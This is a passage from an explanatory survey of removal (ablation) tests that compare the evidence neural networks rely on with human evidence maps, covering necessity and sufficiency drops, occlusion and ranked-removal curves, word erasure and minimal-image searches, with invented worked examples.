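# Removal Tests of Whether Neural Networks Use the Same Evidence as People

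## What a removal test asks and how one is run

In a removal test, an experimenter deletes or hides part of the input to a neural network (some words of a review, a patch of a photograph, some of the points that make up a three-dimensional shape) and measures how the output changes. Researchers also call this an ablation, erasure or lesion test. A neural network, or "model", is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting many internal weights. If people rely on the deleted part for the same task, the change in output helps to show whether the model bases its answer on that evidence or on something else.

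High accuracy does not show that a network uses the same evidence as people. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) trained an image network to tell pictures that contain a closed outline from pictures in which the outline stays open. Psychologists believe that people do this by joining up the line across the whole picture. The network reached 99.95% accuracy, against about 88% for human participants, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the colour or width of the lines. This suggests that the network had not learned the same concept as people, who did as well with white lines as with black.

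A different network, which had access only to patches of 33 by 33 pixels, still came close to 90%, because the end of a short line segment often showed that an outline was open. No human designer had noticed this shortcut. The two networks failed on different variants of the pictures, so the original one probably did not depend on that shortcut, but what it did depend on remained unclear. A removal test addresses this problem more directly by removing specific evidence.

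### The four steps

1. Obtain a human map, a record of which parts of the input people use for the task.
2. Choose the part to remove. If the map is a set of marked words, the part is that set. If the map is graded (reading time per word, say, or clicks per region), the experimenter needs a cut-off, such as the top tenth of the pixels.
3. Choose the fill-in, which is whatever takes the place of the removed part. Words can simply disappear, or a placeholder symbol can stand in for them. An image region needs some content: grey, blur or a generated background. The choice matters because an altered input may look unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.
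4. Run the model on the altered input and compare the result with what happens after the removal of an equally large part chosen at random.

The comparison in step 4 matters because deleting any ten words from a review disturbs it somewhat. The test measures how much more the output changes when the deleted words are the ones people marked than when they are chosen at random. Experimenters average over several random draws because a single draw can happen to include unusually important or unimportant words.

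### What human maps record, and what they miss

Eye movements seem the most natural source, since people produce them while doing the task. *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2024) used webcam recordings of people searching a passage in English, Spanish or German for the answer to a question. To test how well reading time identifies the correct answer, the study measured the chance that people spent longer on a word in the answer than on a randomly chosen word elsewhere in the passage, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was about 0.6 for English and Spanish and about 0.7 for German, which had only 19 participants.

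That signal is weak, and although webcams are imprecise, discarding the worst recordings barely strengthened it. Readers have to look at many words before they reach the answer, and they may need the surrounding words to recognise it. Long looks can also reflect difficulty, since in all three languages people who spent longer on a text were more likely to answer wrongly.

Clicks are cheaper to collect than eye movements. *BubbleView* (Kim, Bylinskii and colleagues, 2017) reports ten experiments with an interface in which participants see a blurred image and click to reveal small circles of it in full sharpness. The clicks approximate eye fixations on charts, photographs and web pages. But people click more slowly than they move their eyes, and they consciously choose what to examine. They don't need to click on what they can already make out in the blur, so a click map may leave out evidence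 such as overall layout.

Click maps also differ from one another. *Learning what and where to attend* (2018) describes a game, ClickMe, that yielded 472,946 maps of the parts people consider useful for recognising an object. In a follow-up test, participants had to detect animals in briefly shown pictures with only some parts visible. They did better when ClickMe maps determined the visible parts than when maps from Salicon did, which tracks the mouse as people explore an image and so records what attracts attention. This suggests that the parts that attract attention are not always the ones that identify the animal.

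A third source is ratings. One collection of film-review snippets has a sentiment rating from −2 to 2 for every phrase. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, turned these into a map by keeping each phrase whose rating was stronger than that of any smaller phrase inside it. The map covers all the strongly worded passages but is less informative about which of them a reader would rely on to judge the whole snippet.

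For text, the most common human map is a rationale, meaning the words an annotator highlights as evidence for a label. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) combined seven datasets of rationales into a benchmark. They measured agreement between annotators on six of them, and it ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also point out that a rationale can justify the label without containing all the evidence, since an annotator who has found one good reason may stop looking. For some of the datasets, they therefore commissioned a second round in which annotators marked all the evidence.

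Which words get highlighted depends on who marks them and on the instructions. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, hired crowdworkers to mark important words in two datasets. On the question-answering dataset, about 17% of responses from a loosely screened group contained no marked words, compared with 1.7% from a strictly screened group. Some workers who passed the strict screening still marked only the first word or scattered marks over punctuation. Workers the researchers had vetted by hand marked the fewest words when told to mark a word only if removing it would lower their confidence in the answer. The workers also knew the correct answer before they started, so their marks justify that answer and may not show how a reader would have found it.

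### Two drops

Write m(x) for the score, usually a probability, that a model assigns to its own original answer on the input x. Let r be the chosen part. Then:

necessity drop = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency drop = m(x) − m(r alone)

DeYoung and colleagues call these comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and language researchers mostly use the same names. A large necessity drop means the model loses confidence without the part, and a small sufficiency drop means the part is enough by itself. A negative value means the model became more confident after the deletion, which would be odd if the deleted words had been the reason for its answer. Published numbers can't always be compared directly, because Carton and colleagues subtract the sufficiency drop from 1, so a higher number is better in their results.

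Take an invented example. A sentiment model reads a favourable film review in which people have marked the words that show the reviewer's opinion.

| Input | Score for "positive" | Drop from the full review |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | 0.92 | – |
| Without the marked words | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Without equally many random words | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Marked words alone | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Equally many random words alone | 0.58 | 0.34 |
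| Empty input | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The necessity drop for the marked words is 0.32. Random removal accounts for 0.07 of that, so the remaining 0.25 is specific to these words. The sufficiency drop is only 0.04, compared with 0.34 for the same number of random words. So this model depends heavily on the human evidence and barely needs the other words.

The score on empty input is the baseline for the other scores. With no text, the model's score is 0.50, which favours neither label. The full review adds 0.42 to that, and removing the marked words takes away about three quarters of the gain. Normalised versions of the two scores build on this comparison. The table also shows that the marked words alone raise the score 0.38 above the baseline, and the remaining words alone raise it 0.10. These gains total 0.48, more than the 0.42 from the full review, so the two sets of words must overlap a little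 in what they contribute.

Now suppose that a second model has the same accuracy on the full review, 0.92, but stays at 0.90 without the marked words. This model does not need the marked words, though it might still use them. If it scores 0.88 on the marked words alone, the marked words and the rest of the review are each enough on their own. If it scores 0.52, barely above its score on an empty review, it is getting its answer from other words, perhaps the name of an admired director.

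### Why one drop is not enough

Two very small models illustrate the point. Each outputs 1 for "positive" and 0 otherwise, and each is given a review that contains both of the words it responds to.

The OR model outputs 1 if the review contains "superb" or "moving". If a review contains both, deleting "superb" leaves the output at 1 because "moving" is still there, so the necessity drop is 0. Keeping only "superb" also gives an output of 1. The same is true of "moving", so either word is sufficient but neither is necessary.

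The AND model outputs 1 only if "not" and "bad" both occur, so each word is necessary but neither is sufficient. Deleting "bad" lowers the output from 1 to 0, but "bad" alone also gives 0.

| Model | Part tested | Necessity drop | Sufficiency drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | One word | 0 | 0 |
| OR | Both words | 1 | 0 |
| AND | One word | 1 | 1 |
| AND | Both words | 1 | 0 |

An experimenter who measured only necessity would conclude that the OR model doesn't use "superb", and one who measured only sufficiency would conclude that the AND model doesn't use "bad". When the chosen part is the whole pair, the rows for the two models are identical, so the experimenter has to test smaller parts to tell the models apart.

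Both cases occur in real annotations. Carton and colleagues describe a Wikipedia comment in which annotators had marked only one of two personal attacks. The marked attack alone fully reproduced the classifier's verdict, but deleting it lowered the score by only 0.001 because the other attack was still there. Their second example involves checking a claim about the year an album was released. The annotators had not marked the album's title, without which the date is of little use, and the model's score fell by 0.995 when it was given only the marked words.

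Many methods implicitly assume that such cases do not arise. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, write that erasure tests rely partly on different parts of an input contributing independently of each other, an assumption they decline to endorse. It is false for both the OR and AND models.

### The analogy with brain lesions

The word "lesion" comes from neurology, where researchers infer what a brain region does from what a patient loses when it is damaged or removed. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* gives the case of the patient H.M., who lost most of his ability to form new memories after surgeons removed tissue that consisted mainly of the hippocampus. Researchers inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring memories. The method is appealing because it gives causal evidence, linking the loss of a region to the loss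 of a behaviour. Most of the removal tests on neural networks discussed in later sections remove part of the input and leave the network intact.

The analogy carries a warning that the effect of removing a part may not reveal what the part did. The psychologist Richard Gregory, in a recollection published by Web of Stories, explained this with a radio. Removing a component may make the radio howl, but that does not make the component a howl suppressor, because what remains is a different system in which every other part works under new conditions. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* explains that a brain injury usually disturbs connected regions that look undamaged, so finding the lesion does not locate the lost function. Similarly, in text, deleting "not" from "not bad at all" should lower the score for "positive", even though "not" is hardly a positive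 word.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the lesion method on a system that engineers understand completely. They disabled the transistors of a simulated 1970s chip one at a time and checked whether three video games would still start. In 1,565 cases all three games still started, and in 1,560 none did. Some transistors stopped only one game, but Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". None of these is a "Donkey Kong transistor", because they carry out simple operations such as addition, which a given game may or may not need.

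Removing one thing at a time can hide how important it is. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, removed parts of a small network that plays Space Invaders, rather than parts of its input. Deleting one particular neuron with all eleven of its connections hardly changed the score, but deleting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single removal. They discovered the neuron's importance only when they removed parts in many different combinations.

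Seghier and Price (2023), in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, describe two ways a brain function can depend on a pair of regions. In the OR case, either region can support the function, so a symptom appears only after damage to both. In the AND case, the function needs both regions, so damage to either causes the symptom. They also quote an older conclusion by Grobstein, that lesion studies can prove a circuit adequate for a behaviour but cannot prove it necessary. Seghier and Price think this is too strong as a general rule, but something like it holds for input removal. If a model keeps its answer without the marked words, the remaining words were evidently enough. If the answer changes, the cause may be the missing information or the oddness of the remaining text.

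### Faithfulness and plausibility

Removal tests were developed largely to check explanations of what models do. Jacovi and Goldberg define an explanation's plausibility as how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that looks sensible but has nothing to do with how the model reached the prediction. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation like this may be the worst case, because the judge will believe it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) keeps this distinction and adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps its user do something.

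A human map is plausible more or less by definition, since it consists of what people point to. The two drops help measure whether it is also a faithful account of a given model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since anyone able to judge it would already understand the model. A removal test can respect this even when people supply the map, because they only choose what gets deleted and the result depends on the model's output. The score should follow the model's own answer, right or wrong, because a test tied to the correct label would reintroduce human expectations.

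One scoring method can agree better with people about which words matter, while another better identifies the words that affect the model's output. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared two ways of scoring how important each word was to a model. One used attention weights, numbers inside the model that set how strongly each word contributes to the next computation. The other was LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results. Attention agreed better with the human-marked words (0.417 against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores). But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence more, by 0.187 on average against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random deletion. LIME may have some advantage in the deletion test because it derives its scores from altered inputs. On a fact-checking dataset in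 the same benchmark, LIME did better on both measures.

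## 2013–2017: Removing the most and the least relevant parts first

Psychologists ran removal tests on people before computer scientists ran them on image networks. Gosselin and Schyns (2001) introduced one such method in *Bubbles*. It hides a picture behind a grey mask with a few small, soft-edged windows at random positions, and people categorise what they can see. If a region helps with the task, they answer correctly more often when a window uncovers it.

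### Random windows on a face

Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001), in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, tried this on 45 students. All saw the same ten faces, each with a neutral and a happy expression. One third named the person, one third judged the person's sex, and one third judged whether the face was expressive. The researchers split each face into layers, from coarse shading to fine detail, and placed windows in each layer separately. They adjusted the number of windows to keep accuracy at 75%. Naming a face took 33 windows on average, judging its sex 20, and judging its expression 15.

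Each region's score is the number of correct trials in which it was visible divided by the total number of trials in which it was visible. If a region was visible in 200 trials and people answered 170 of them correctly, its score is 0.85. If all regions were equally useful, each would score about 0.75, so this region helps people answer correctly.

In the finest layer, students who named the faces used the eyes, mouth and chin, those who judged sex used the eye on the left of the image, and those who judged expression used the mouth. Because the human maps differed by task even though the pictures were the same, a map from one task may be the wrong standard for a model trained on another.

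Bonnar and colleagues also ran the procedure on a computer program that compared the visible fragments with stored pictures of the faces. The program's map only partly matched the students' maps, because people did not always use the regions where the faces differed most. Gibson, Wasserman and colleagues (2005) later applied the method to pigeons and found that pigeons and people used overlapping features. The method needs only right and wrong answers, so it can compare observers that cannot explain their choices.

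### A grey square moved across the image

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image network recognises an object or merely uses its surroundings. They had trained the network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They covered part of a photograph with a grey square, recorded the probability the network assigned to the correct category, and repeated this with the square at different positions across the whole image. Low values on the resulting map of probabilities mark the regions the network needs.

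In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when a square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in one of the network's upper layers responded to the text on the car, but covering a wheel lowered the probability of the correct answer most. A strong internal response to a region is therefore poor evidence that the answer depends on that region.

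Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was localising the objects. Three photographs are too few to establish how often it did so. The grey square also has two weaknesses. It covers one place at a time, so if the network can identify a dog from either its face or its body, the score may stay high wherever the square goes. Grey is also only one possible fill. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant from 2014 that uses random pixels instead.

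### Removing regions in ranked order

By 2015 there were several ways to compute a model map, but no objective measure of which map was best. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, proposed to treat each map as a prediction. If a map is right, removing the regions it ranks highest should lower the model's score fastest. Their procedure was as follows:

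1. Compute the map for the category that the network itself predicts.
2. Divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of it, and rank the squares by their score on the map.
3. Replace every pixel in the top-ranked square with a random colour, and record the network's score for its original answer.
4. Leave that square as it is and do the same to the next one, until 100 squares (15.7% of the image) are gone.
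5. Average the resulting curves over 5,040 images, with ten repetitions to reduce the effect of chance.
6. Repeat the procedure with the squares in random order, as the baseline.

They called this order "most relevant first" and summarised each curve by the area over it:

area over the curve = (1 / (L + 1)) × the sum, for k = 0 to L, of [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)]

Here f is the score, x₀ is the original image, xₖ is the image after k removals and L is the number of removals. The published figure is the average over all images. Each term in the sum is the necessity drop for the k highest-ranked regions, so the area is an average necessity drop over parts of increasing size. Averaging over sizes avoids choosing a single cut-off on a graded map.

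Take an invented image with many regions, of which the experimenter removes four:

| Regions removed | Most relevant first | Random order | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Area over the curve | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

When the most relevant regions are removed first, the drops are 0, 0.30, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.65, an average of 0.41. Random removal gives 0.14, so the ranking accounts for the other 0.27.

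Samek and colleagues compared three kinds of map on three sets of photographs. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output to divide the network's score among the pixels, had the largest area on all three. Several of the researchers had helped develop that method, but the test doesn't use any of its rules. Deconvolution, Zeiler and Fergus's technique for projecting the network's activity back onto the image, came second. Sensitivity maps, which measure how the score responds to tiny changes in each pixel, did worse than random order on one set. The score can respond to tiny changes in pixels outside the region that supports the answer.

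The advantage over random order was larger for photographs of objects than for scenes. Cluttered scenes have evidence almost everywhere, so even random removal destroys some of it. A smaller area on one set of images therefore does not mean that the map is worse than one tested on another set.

### What the reverse order adds

A curve may fall steeply because the map identified the right regions, or because the network is so easily disturbed that replacing any region lowers its score. In an appendix, Samek and colleagues therefore also removed the least relevant regions first and measured the area between the two curves. In the invented example, this is 0.41 − 0.04 = 0.37. Suppose another network also has an area of 0.41 when the most relevant regions are removed first, but 0.38 when the least relevant are removed first. The gap is only 0.03, so the ranking made almost no difference, and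 most of the fall came from replacing regions at all, regardless of which ones.

Removing regions in random order would also expose that fragility, but removing the least relevant regions first tests the bottom of the ranking as well. A map might put the five most important regions at the top but scatter other useful regions among the irrelevant ones. The curve for removing the most relevant regions first would then start steeply, as it should, but the curve for removing the least relevant first would fall too early.

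Removing the least relevant parts first also measures the sufficiency drop for parts of every size, because the top of the ranking stays in place and each point on the curve gives the drop for the part that remains. Testing whether a small part is enough requires removing nearly everything else, but the main comparison by Samek and colleagues stopped after removing 15.7% of the image.

Later work confirmed that the choice of order can change the result. In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) tested eight kinds of map with two measures derived from these curves. Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels first, and a low area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from an uninformative image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a high area is good. Insertion resembles least-relevant-first removal in reverse.

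Integrated gradients sums how sensitive the network's score is to each pixel as the image changes from blank to the real one. It had the best deletion score (0.059) but the second-worst insertion score (0.500). RISE derives its map from many randomly masked copies of the image, much as Bubbles does for people. It had the best insertion score (0.642) but ranked sixth on deletion (0.134). Anyone claiming that one map is more faithful than another therefore needs to specify the test.

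The gap between the curves also depends on what replaces the removed regions. Samek and colleagues compared blur, the average colour at each location and two kinds of random colour. With blur, the score fell little even when they removed the most relevant regions, presumably because the network could still use what remained visible. Random colours produced the widest gap, but they also made the score fall faster when the least relevant regions were removed first. The strange pixels may have caused some of that fall, a problem that later researchers tried to solve by retraining networks on the altered images.

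Samek and colleagues left human judgement out of the test, as Jacovi and Goldberg later did. But the procedure works with any ranking of the parts, including one taken from a human map.

### Erasing words

Text comes already divided into units. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, deleted single words from sentences in film reviews and measured the effect on a model's prediction of the correct sentiment. Let p be the probability of the correct label and S = −log p, which is small when the model is confident and right. Then:

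importance of a word = (S without the word − S) / S

The value is an average over the test sentences that contain the word. The formula in the paper subtracts in the opposite order, but the order used here matches the signs of the published scores. If deleting a word lowers p from 0.9 to 0.5, S rises from 0.105 to 0.693 and the importance is 5.6. A fall from 0.5 to 0.1 is the same drop in probability, but the importance is only 2.3.

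The study compared a simple recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word, with two LSTMs, which add gates that control what the network retains. The importance of "masterpiece" was 3.3 for the simple network, 32 for an LSTM that processed the text in one direction and 104 for one that processed it in both. For "greatest", the scores were 0.7, 5.6 and 9.5. Li and colleagues inferred that LSTMs are better at focusing on words that indicate sentiment. They may be right, but dividing by S also inflates the scores of a model that was already more confident.

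A human reader would pick these words too. But some words had negative importance, meaning that the model did better without them. One was "skip" in the favourable line "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". The model apparently used the same evidence as a reader but processed it incorrectly, whereas a reader understands that the advice is to skip work rather than the film.

This case is visible because Li and colleagues scored the correct label. If the model answered "negative", a test that scored that answer instead would show a large necessity drop for "skip", which would look like agreement with people. A removal test can show that a word matters to a model without showing that the model interprets it as a reader does.

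Deleting one word at a time also misses cases like the OR model, in which either of two words is enough to produce the model's label. So Li and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes it.

A review of 120 words has about 10³⁶ subsets, which is too many to try, so the researchers trained a second program by trial and error to keep or delete each word. The reward was 1 divided by the number of deleted words if the label changed, and 0 otherwise. Changing the label with two deletions gave a reward of 0.5, and changing it with ten gave 0.1. A penalty discouraged scattered deletions.

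Li and colleagues applied this to hotel reviews, where the models had to predict separate ratings for rooms, service, value and location. For a model that used attention weights, the program found short passages about the relevant aspect. For an LSTM, it needed more deletions and sometimes removed passages about other aspects. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the attention model was better. However, their evidence consists of sample reviews. The program's choices also depended on each model's internal representations, so a long deletion might also mean that the search missed a shorter one.

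They found the same kind of redundancy inside networks. Their language-tagging models represented each word as a list of 50 numbers, and in one set of these representations, a single position dominated almost every task. When they removed that position and retrained the model, another became dominant. After they removed both and retrained, performance did not fall. A model can depend heavily on one part of its input even when the rest contains enough information for the task.

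### Comparing maps without removing anything

*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) collected human maps on a large scale and compared them directly with model maps. In visual question answering, a person or model answers a question about an image, such as "How many players are visible in the image?" Participants saw a blurred image and sharpened parts of it by rubbing them with the mouse.

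The researchers tried three versions of the task. In one, participants did not know the answer and sometimes stopped too soon, for instance after finding two of three players. In another, they saw the correct answer and sharpened only what someone else would need to reach it. In the third, they saw both the answer and the sharp original, and had to imagine what a person without the original would need.

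To choose between these versions, Das and colleagues asked new participants to answer the questions from the partly sharpened images:

| Image shown to the new participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Sharpened without knowing the answer | 75.2% |
| Sharpened knowing the answer | 78.7% |
| Sharpened knowing the answer and seeing the original | 71.2% |
| Original image | 80.0% |

This is a sufficiency test on people. Their accuracy with the best version was only 1.3 percentage points lower than with the original. But the comparison doesn't include accuracy on a fully blurred image, so it is unclear how many questions people could have answered from the blur or by guessing.

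Using that version, the researchers collected maps for almost 60,000 pairs of images and questions. They compared some of these with the attention weights of two leading models of the time, which answered 58.9% and 62.1% of questions correctly. They reduced each map to a 14-by-14 grid, ranked the cells and computed the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

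| Map compared with the human maps | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Another person's map for the same question | 0.623 |
| Predicted eye movements of people viewing freely | 0.497 |
| A fixed map of the image centre | 0.458 |
| The more accurate model (best of its three maps) | 0.264 |
| The less accurate model | 0.249 |
| A random map | 0.000 |

Das and colleagues concluded that the models did not seem to look at the same regions as people. To check the influence of the centre, they dropped all human maps that correlated positively with the centre map. The correlation between predicted eye movements and the remaining human maps fell to −0.063, and the models' correlations fell to between 0.038 and 0.114.

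In *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks*, Lai, Khan and colleagues (2019) objected that mouse-based maps are noisy and differ from real eye movements. They also argued that dropping the centred maps leaves a biased selection, and that rank correlation is sensitive to the centre. Using eye-tracking data and other measures, they still found a gap between people and models, though on three different tasks.

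A gap between the maps does not establish that models and people use different evidence. The table shows why overlap is a poor guide to reliance. The centre map is the same for every image and question, so no question could be answered from it, yet it agrees with people far better than the two models' maps do. Questions are likely to be about objects near the centre, which raises the agreement of any map that favours the centre.

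A region with a high attention weight can also contribute little to the answer. For example, a model might multiply a value from each region by an attention weight and add up the results. If region A has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, and region B has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5, the output is 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.59. If people also concentrate on region A, the model's attention map agrees well with theirs, but setting A's value to zero lowers the output by only 0.09, compared with 0.50 for B. Even when a region drives the output, the model may use its colour while people use its shape.

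Low overlap is just as ambiguous. If the question is about the colour of a team's shirts, a person may sharpen one player while a model gives most weight to another, so both use the same kind of evidence but from different places.

Das and colleagues asked whether the regions in their maps were necessary or sufficient for answering. They noted that any region containing a sufficient region is also sufficient, and that a necessary region is hard to define because people can often still answer after random pixels are blacked out. With a model, researchers can at least hide the region that people sharpened and measure the effect. Starting in 2019, researchers ran a related test on text by deleting words in order of their attention weights.

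## 2016–2025: The smallest part that is still enough

An experimenter can also keep removing material until recognition fails, then examine the last part that was still enough for an answer. If people and a network need the same evidence, their smallest sufficient parts should look alike. Researchers have run this search on photographs and sentences, and the results depend heavily on whether the search stopped when people failed or when a network did.

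### Where people stop recognising an object

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, started with ten pictures of things such as a horse, an eagle and a pair of glasses. If at least half of the participants recognised the object, the researchers tested slightly reduced versions of the picture. Four were crops with sides 20% shorter, each keeping a different corner, and another showed the whole picture at 20% lower resolution. Any version that people still recognised became the next starting point.

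The search ends at a minimal image, which at least half of people recognise although fewer than half recognise any reduced version of it. Each picture contained about 15 of these on average, and they can be as small as 10 by 10 pixels. Ullman and colleagues measured how suddenly recognition fails at this point:

recognition gap = share of people who recognise the minimal image − share who recognise a reduced version

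If 90% of people recognise the minimal image and 20% recognise the reduced one, the gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer vision algorithms given the same crops. Ullman and colleagues inferred that people use features and processes that are critical for recognition and that the models lack.

*Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images* (Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman, 2017) later examined what the last reduction removes by comparing minimal images with their unrecognisable versions. In one pair the reduction had removed a piece of contour, and in another the point where two contours met. The researchers then altered such details directly, for example by recolouring no more than four pixels to remove the dark spot of a horse's eye, or by redrawing part of a bicycle so that its tubes were no longer straight. Many of these changes made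 significantly fewer people recognise the object. This suggests that recognition depends on particular relations between parts, although the evidence is about people only.

The inference about machines has a weakness, because the crops came from a search for the point where people fail. A network could have an equally sharp limit at a different crop size, and a test on these crops would miss it. Suppose that people's recognition falls from 0.90 to 0.20 when a crop shrinks from 20 pixels to 16, and a network's falls from 0.95 to 0.05 when a crop shrinks from 40 pixels to 32. The network may score 0.02 and 0.01 on the 20-pixel and 16-pixel crops, so its sharp drop would not appear there. Likewise, people may score 0.98 and 0.97 on the 40-pixel and 32-pixel crops, so a test at those sizes would miss their drop.

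### Letting the network choose the crops

Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the limits of what networks themselves can recognise. They gave three networks every possible square crop of a given size from 500 photographs. They then compared each crop with crops that were two pixels smaller or shifted by one pixel. They called a crop fragile if either change turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse.

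For a network called ResNet, almost 8% of crops with sides 20% as long as the picture's were fragile, meaning that some two-pixel reduction changed whether the network was right. Almost 2% of crops with sides 80% as long were fragile. The network went from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong. Losing evidence for the right answer can't explain the changes from wrong to right, because the network did better after losing a strip of pixels.

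The difference between the crops affected people much less than it affected the network. Srivastava and colleagues showed 40 pairs of crops to online participants, with a separate group seeing each crop in a pair. People's accuracy differed by 14.5 percentage points on average, while the network's confidence differed by 56. This is the reverse of the 2016 result, and it has the same weakness, since the researchers selected these pairs because the network's answer changed.

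Comparing locations avoids this problem, because it uses people's minimal images and the network's own fragile crops. The two sets overlapped by less than 6% on six of the original pictures. People's minimal images were centred on meaningful parts, such as the eagle's head and wing, while the network's crops contained mostly background. Six pictures is a small sample, and the two searches followed different rules, but this comparison is better evidence of a difference than the size of either gap.

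Funke and colleagues then repeated the 2016 search with a network in the place of the participants:

1. Scale the picture to 224 by 224 pixels and continue only if the network gives the correct category a probability of at least 0.5.
2. Make reduced versions as in the human experiment, by cutting the sides by 20% towards each corner or lowering the resolution by 20%.
3. Keep the version with the highest probability for the correct category. If several are close to 1, rank them by log(p / (1 − p)), which is 6.9 for a probability of 0.999 and 9.2 for 0.9999.
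4. Repeat until every reduced version falls below 0.5. The last picture above 0.5 is the network's minimal image.
5. Subtract the probability for the best reduced version from the probability for the minimal image.

The average gap on the original pictures was 0.99. For the pair of glasses, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in a single step.

Step 5 is stricter than the rule in the human experiment, which used the worst reduced version. For example, if a minimal image scores 0.90 and its reduced versions score 0.45, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, the gap is 0.80 using the worst version and 0.45 using the best. A filter also raised the human figure. Funke and colleagues learned from the original team that its average covered only minimal images that more than 65% of people recognised and reduced versions that fewer than 20% did, so the gap could not have been below 0.45.

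The search was greedy, so it followed only the best version at each step, whereas the human search followed every version that people still recognised. But a variant that considered every crop position, not just the four corners, gave similar gaps.

A bigger limitation is that all of these results come from one network, BagNet-33. Funke and colleagues chose it because it can work with pictures of 33 by 33 pixels, and standard networks are not built for pictures that small. It is the same kind of network as the small-patch network in their closed-outline task. Only three of the nine usable pictures passed step 1, and about 60% of 1,000 further photographs did. They think the number was low partly because it was difficult to match each picture to the network's fixed categories, and partly because of overconfidence, the tendency of networks to give one category nearly all the probability.

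Overconfidence probably also inflates the network's gap of 0.99. If a network rarely gives middling probabilities, its confidence will jump from near 1 to near 0 wherever it crosses 0.5. The human score is the share of people who recognize a crop, and it falls more gradually because people do not all fail at the same crop. The difference between 0.99 and 0.71 is therefore no reason to think that the network is more sensitive than people.

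Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, found the same sharp fall in a network with a different design from BagNet-33, trained on small grey pictures in ten categories. The network's confidence fell by an average of 0.64 between each of its minimal patches and the best slightly smaller patch inside it. They also tested the minimal images that people had produced for two of the 2016 pictures, an aeroplane and a bird, and found an average fall of 0.11, close to the original 0.14.

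Fonaryov and Lindenbaum think part of the difference comes from the task. Their network chose from ten categories, while the people in 2016 could name anything. A small piece of a wheel is enough to pick "automobile" if the alternatives are birds, frogs and trees. A network with a short list can therefore often still classify a crop that has become too small or too blurry for people to name without one, so its score barely falls.

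The correction therefore removes the original argument, because a small machine gap on crops chosen by people doesn't show that machines lack features critical for recognition. Funke and colleagues point out that the same reasoning, applied to the 2019 result, would imply that people lack such features. But the correction doesn't show that people and machines share these features. Although both have a sharp limit, Funke and colleagues say that the precise minimal features differ.

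BagNet-33's crops also don't show what other networks need, because BagNet-33 processes small patches separately, while many networks can relate distant parts of a picture. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, trained networks that could combine local features across the whole picture, then shuffled the positions of those features. Accuracy fell a lot for line drawings but only a little for photographs of animals. So how much a network depends on the arrangement of parts varies with the pictures as well as with its design.

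### Deleting words until "did" is left

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) introduced a similar search for text, called input reduction. It repeatedly deletes the least important word, recalculating the importance of the remaining words each time, for as long as the answer stays the same. A word's importance is the necessity drop for that word alone. Testing every word at every step is slow, so Feng and colleagues estimated importance from the gradient, which measures how the output responds to tiny changes in each word's internal representation. They also explored several deletion orders at once to find the shortest remainder.

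They applied this to three tasks. In the first, the model answers a question by picking out words from a passage. In the second, it reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it answers a question about an image. The search shortened only the question or the second sentence and left the passage, the first sentence or the image intact.

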